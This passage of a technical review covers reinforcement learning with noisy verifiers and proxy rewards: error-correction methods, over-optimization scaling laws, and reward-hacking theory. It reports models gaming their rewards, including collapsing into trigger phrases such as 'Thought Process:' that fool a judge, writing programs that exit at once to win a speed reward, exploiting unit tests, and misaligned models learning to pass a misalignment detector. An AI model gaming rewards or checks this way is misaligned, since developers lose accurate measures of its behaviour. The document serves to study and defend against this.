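| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rewarding successful appeals did worse than the rule-based rewards on three of the four models, perhaps because the small judge also accepted some wrong answers. The judge's individual mistakes do less damage when it is used only to estimate a rate.

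These runs don't separate the effect of the estimated rate from the other changes to GRPO. The corrected runs also dropped the division by the group's standard deviation and learned from groups in which every verdict was the same. A run that replaced the estimate with a constant would show how much the appeals contributed.

### Errors that strike a whole group

If random errors mostly slow learning, developers may not need to correct for them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested training without a correction on code generation. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. With a chosen probability, they reversed every test result for all eight responses to a prompt. They drew new errors each time the prompt came up in training.

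The average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.487 before training. With an error-free verifier, it rose to 0.890, averaged over two evaluations late in training. It was within 0.01 of that at every tested error rate up to 20%. It was 0.014 lower at 25% and 0.020 lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above.

The uncertainty is larger than most of these losses. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and even at a 5% error rate it extends to a loss of 4.3 points. The intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of validation problems. The results therefore don't establish that developers can ignore a 20% error rate.

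Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of error. It changes every advantage from A to −A, so with an error rate of p the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At a 20% rate of whole-group errors, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Errors on individual responses do more damage because they scramble the ranking within the group. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct and the error rate is 10%. Whole-group errors leave the ranking intact 90% of the time. With independent errors, the verifier accepts only the correct response 43% of the time. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses keeps 80% of its size with whole-group errors and 70% with independent errors.

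Plesner and colleagues found the same order in training. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's final reward was 0.883 with whole-group errors, 0.863 when they reversed all the test results for individual responses, and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each. This difference may help explain why Rad and colleagues, who flipped verdicts individually, saw larger losses. Rad and colleagues also trained for only two passes through the data, so their noisy runs had less time to catch up.

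Noise was also less harmful in the MBPP task because a response without a code block lost 0.25 points regardless of errors in the test results. The model could therefore learn the required format from a reliable signal even when half of the test verdicts were reversed.

The measured effect of verifier errors also depends on the metric. At a 40% error rate, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was unchanged.

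Natural errors can be much worse. When a 4-billion-parameter language model judged programs by predicting the test results instead of running the tests, validation reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward given by the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge from the same family, validation reward peaked at 0.871. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge and caution that the experiment doesn't identify which kind of mistake caused the difference. But the smaller judge's mistakes came from reading the programs, so it could repeat the same mistake on similar programs.

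### Errors a model can learn to cause

A policy can learn to trigger verifier errors that always favour the same kind of response, but it can't exploit random errors, because they average out over many samples.

For example, suppose a model solves 40% of its problems, and the verifier is perfect except that it accepts every response beginning with "Certainly". At first, 1% of both correct and incorrect responses begin that way, so the false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But responses with the opener always earn 1 point, while the others earn 0.4 on average, so training makes the opener more common. J falls to 0.5 when half of the responses use it and to zero when all of them do. At that point, the model earns full reward whether or not it solves the problem.

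Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues that tested similar triggers on arithmetic tasks. Rewarding wrong answers that contained the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opener "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how common the trigger was at first and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the model to exploit it.

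The same thing happens with real judges. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses.

Some repeatable errors do less harm because training can't steer the policy toward them. In the leaky test suite study, the tests kept accepting the same buggy programs, but training didn't make those programs much more common. Wrong answer keys also do less harm, because each error rewards one wrong answer to one question and teaches the model no trick that works elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct labels with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

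Backward and forward corrections offer little protection against repeatable errors. They treat every acceptance alike, so a response that triggers a false positive still earns as much as a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when it had the true error rates. They also report that nobody had tested either correction against false positives that a policy could learn to trigger.

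Developers therefore need to find and repair exploitable errors, or check the verifier against a more reliable one during training. Occasional checks may not be enough. In the study by Egashira and colleagues, training that would have stalled was only delayed when a perfect verifier was used on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

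Repairing the judge can work better, at least for known triggers. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers collected phrases that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. A new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

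## When the main objective is itself a proxy

Repairing a verifier makes it more accurate at checking correctness, but developers rarely want only correctness. Most methods for handling auxiliary signals evaluate them against the main objective. Gradient-agreement tests drop signals that conflict with it, learned weights rise for signals that improve it, and gates withhold auxiliary rewards until a response has earned the primary one. If the main objective rewards behaviour the developers don't want, these methods will favour that behaviour too.

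### Judging signals by a biased standard

Suppose training can change a model's answers in two ways, by making them better (the first coordinate) or longer (the second). The developers want better answers and don't care about length, so the true direction of improvement is (1, 0). Their main objective is a score that overrates long answers. It points along (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction.

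Of the three available auxiliary signals, A rewards quality and penalizes length, B rewards only length, and C penalizes length more than it rewards quality. The last column of the table shows how well the main objective agrees with the true direction after the developers add each signal at equal weight.

| Signal | Direction | Agreement with main objective | Agreement with true direction | Agreement of the sum with true direction |
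|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A developer who ranks the signals by agreement with the main objective will choose B, which makes the length bias worse. Adding signal A would have cancelled the bias exactly, since the two directions add up to (1.6, 0). An agreement test would reject C, although adding it removes most of the bias. More data wouldn't change the ranking, because these agreement scores contain no sampling error.

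Methods that avoid this comparison can still miss the bias. PACMR-DPO's consistency objective can be satisfied by any stable preference, including a preference for longer responses. TAG automatically chooses the reward that changes the model least as the primary reward, but that reward may not be the closest to the true objective.

Even the case for gating depends on what the developers truly want. In their model of guessing and solving, Li and colleagues consider a true objective that gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a smaller weight of w_A. Solving is then better than guessing only if

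ρ × w_P > w_A

where ρ is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem succeeds. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, solving is better whenever ρ is above 0.11. If the developers valued brevity as much as correctness, a short guess would always be the better response, and a gate on correctness would train the model away from what they wanted. That is an unlikely preference for mathematics, but it could be reasonable for a tool that suggests search terms.

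### Passing a check without doing the task

A model can earn full reward without completing the task. Li and colleagues observed models that earned a reward for fast code by writing programs that exited immediately and solved nothing. The timer measured the running time of those programs correctly. Li and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which reasoning models learned to exploit the unit tests in coding tasks. This is a more serious problem because unit tests are often the primary reward.

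### Hackable rewards

Could developers choose a main objective that is simpler than the true one but still safe to optimize? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, found that this is almost never possible in a strict sense. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two reward functions. In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true objective worse, or the reverse.

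The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, since a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

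Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, counting them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, counting them equally is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5 points) above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values every room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher.

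Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions ranks all policies equally. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. For any finite set of policies, however, some imperfect proxy is unhackable. Language models sample their words, and training adjusts the probabilities continuously, so the negative result is the relevant one for them.

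Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward. This is enough to make the pair hackable, even though it causes no harm. The theorem shows that a policy can improve on the proxy while getting worse on the true reward, but not how often training will find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training, not as full specifications of what developers want, and validating the resulting policy before deployment.

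### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to how developers choose rewards. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

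In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the motorway entrances. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

*Correlated Proxies* also gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) )

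Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the average ratio of new to base probability, taken over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

In the two-direction example, r is 0.8 if quality and length vary independently and by equal amounts under the base policy. If training raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If further training raises χ² to 4 but the proxy gain only to 1.2, the guaranteed gain falls to zero. The developers can't calculate r from the proxy alone, so they need careful judgements of a sample of the base policy's responses.

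*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove, under the paper's assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than unhackability, but a method can achieve it.

The bound is a reason to penalize χ² divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that developers usually penalize. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely, that response contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average that defines KL divergence, but 999 to the average for χ². A χ² penalty therefore does much more to discourage responses that the base model would almost never produce.

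Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations two policies reach as well as their individual actions. An insulin controller that gives slightly smaller doses at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) for the best penalty strength in four simulations.

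| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above |
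| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The penalty on situations and actions recovered most of the possible gain for glucose, but little for pandemic policy, where the proxy left out the political cost of decisions. The language model gave single responses, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for it, and the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The difference between the two kinds of penalty may matter more for agents that take many steps.

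Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength by the true reward it produced, which developers can't do in practice. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. They did not report a run trained on this larger model because they found that, with enough optimization, it could be hacked too.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the policy barely changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases.

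For example, suppose the base model produces errors of at least t points with probability 1/t². Errors of 1,000 points or more then occur in one in a million responses. If training raises that rate to one in a hundred, the average measured reward rises by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Raising the rate of errors of a million points or more from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015.

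For comparison, if the measured reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 could raise its average by at most 0.4 points. If its distribution has heavy tails, a policy can earn an arbitrarily large measured reward while staying almost identical to the base model, so its average true value need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

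Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. But a length bias is not independent of what the model writes, and they say real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text were roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores were ambiguous for random text but roughly normally distributed for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. A search for text with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best result in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13.35.

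This suggests that heavy tails weren't a problem for those two models, but it is weak evidence about later ones. Kwa and colleagues also show only that the harmful policies exist, and they expect ordinary training with a fixed penalty to move further from the base model instead. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, can't have heavy tails, but models can still hack it, as the ones that learned to trigger false positives did.

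### Over-optimization curves

The best-known measurements of how true reward changes during optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the gold model, then used these proxies to guide a 1.2-billion-parameter language model.

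The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fitted two formulas:

- choosing the best of n responses: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

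With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives these values:

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | −0.32 |

The proxy's score kept rising long after the gold reward began to fall. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy, but its gold reward peaked at about the same divergence.

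Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar responses. Purely random errors can't explain the fall. If the gold reward and an independent error are both normally distributed with equal variances, half of any increase in the proxy comes from the gold reward, so the gold reward keeps rising.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

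Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

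Once log M is the smaller term, further optimization brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. More data then helps only slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5 and the attainable gain by about 12%.

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both took their labels directly from the gold reward, sometimes with random noise added. More data therefore brought the proxy closer to the gold reward, which they used to judge it, whereas more human labels would also reproduce the annotators' biases. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. Because of this gap, real training runs may peak earlier than the curves suggest.

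### A less biased outer objective

Methods that learn weights for examples or rewards can use a measure other than the main objective in the outer level. In the two-direction example, even an imperfect outer objective ranks signal A above signal B if its length component is less than half its quality component. The original objective has a length-to-quality ratio of 0.75, so it ranks B above A. The direction (0.95, 0.31) has a ratio of 0.33, and its agreement is 0.57 with A and 0.31 with B.

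The new measure must have different errors from the old one. Members of reward-model ensembles share errors because they learn from similar data, so another judge model trained on similar data may add little. For explanations of mathematics, a more independent measure might be whether students who read them can then solve a similar problem. Testing students is slow and expensive, but an outer level that sets only a few weights needs far fewer measurements than a training reward does.

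Weights learned from the new measure can overfit it, as MeRL's probably did with its validation questions. Training has fewer ways to exploit errors in the measure when it adjusts a handful of weights than when it adjusts the millions of parameters in a policy, but developers should still hold out some of the new judgements to check the result.

### Fresh judgements and early stopping

Collecting new human judgements during training helps account for changes in the model's responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that distances add up across rounds and that each new proxy has the same constants. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of training over a distance of 4 raises the gold reward by 1.23. Four rounds over a distance of 1 each, with a new reward model each time, raise it by 1 per round, for a total of 4.

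This estimate is probably optimistic. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. Also, while new labels can correct a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, they can't correct a bias that the annotators still have.

Fresh judgements are also useful for monitoring. Developers can ask careful people to score 200 recent responses, then calculate the correlation between those scores and the main objective. A true correlation of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a fall to 0.5 would be easy to see. Rare failures are harder to catch this way. If the model exploits the reward in 1% of responses, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no examples. Adding the responses with the highest rewards to the sample makes exploits easier to find.

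Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says researchers limit the number of reinforcement learning steps so that the model doesn't learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

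Stopping at exactly the right point matters little if the curve is smooth. In the example, stopping at a divergence of 4 or 16 instead of 7.4 loses at most 10% of the best gain. But it is hard to tell when the peak has passed, because the measured reward is still rising. Some failures are also sudden, like the late collapse of the 30-billion-parameter model in the tests of TAG. Early stopping therefore depends on frequent checks with an independent measure. It also can't correct an objective that points the wrong way from the start, since a shorter run in the direction (0.8, 0.6) still makes answers longer.

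### Training on a test or holding it back

All these checks need some measure that training hasn't optimized. A developer with a promising but imperfect signal therefore has to choose between adding it to training and keeping it as a test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for discussing AI safety research), argues for keeping it as a test.

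The post imagines a developer with many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. Each idea has a 10% chance of working. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes is aligned:

odds after passing = (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test

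If the developer keeps the test out of training and retrains from scratch after each failure, the odds that a passing model is aligned are (0.9/0.1) × (0.1/0.9) = 1, or a 50% chance. If the developer instead penalizes test failures in the training loss, misaligned models will probably learn to pass. The first ratio then falls from 9 to 1, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is only 10%, the same as before the test.

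The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by stopping strangers and asking them to translate a phrase. This will probably work, but if a poster has offered a million pounds for translating that phrase at the next corner, most of the people who turn up there will have looked it up.

The argument for training on the signal starts from the same formula, since training changes the odds before the test as well as the test's reliability. A signal might push the model towards the intended behaviour while the model is still too weak to fake it, and that behaviour might last. The table adds two invented cases of this kind to the two from the post.

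| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, only hides failures | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| In training, helps somewhat | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% | 2.1 |
| In training, helps a lot | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |

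In the last row, the test has become useless, but the developer is still better off than with the held-out test. Training on the signal is better if it raises the initial odds by a larger factor than it lowers the test's ratio. If the ratio falls from 9 to 1, the share of aligned models would have to rise from 10% to above 50%. With a weaker test, which aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, training would only have to more than double the odds, even if it made the test useless.

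Holding back the test in the first row also means doing an average of 5.6 complete training runs to get a model that passes. A developer who can afford only one run has an 18% chance of getting a passing model, and otherwise has to choose between using a model that failed and having no model.

The case for holding back also assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently, which a comment on the post questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the second run, that chance is only 10%, and if it comes on the third, about 1%. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes would get an aligned model no more often than one who used no test. Repeated failures should therefore count as evidence against the whole approach.

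The post acknowledges that the strategy helps only if some ideas work and others don't. It also works less well if developers use the test results to decide what to try next, because this gradually fits their choices to the test. Machine learning researchers routinely do this with validation data, and the post notes that the resulting overfitting is usually much milder than overfitting from training on that data directly.

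The value of training on most auxiliary signals depends mainly on whether a model can satisfy them more easily than the true objective. A model can easily earn a reward for passing a fixed list of honesty questions by learning the answers, so the list is more valuable as a test. A reward for correct intermediate steps in a proof is harder to earn without reasoning through the proof, so training on it may improve the model enough to justify losing the test. Developers with two tests can train on one and hold back the other, but this protects the second test only if learning to pass the first doesn't also teach the model to pass the second.
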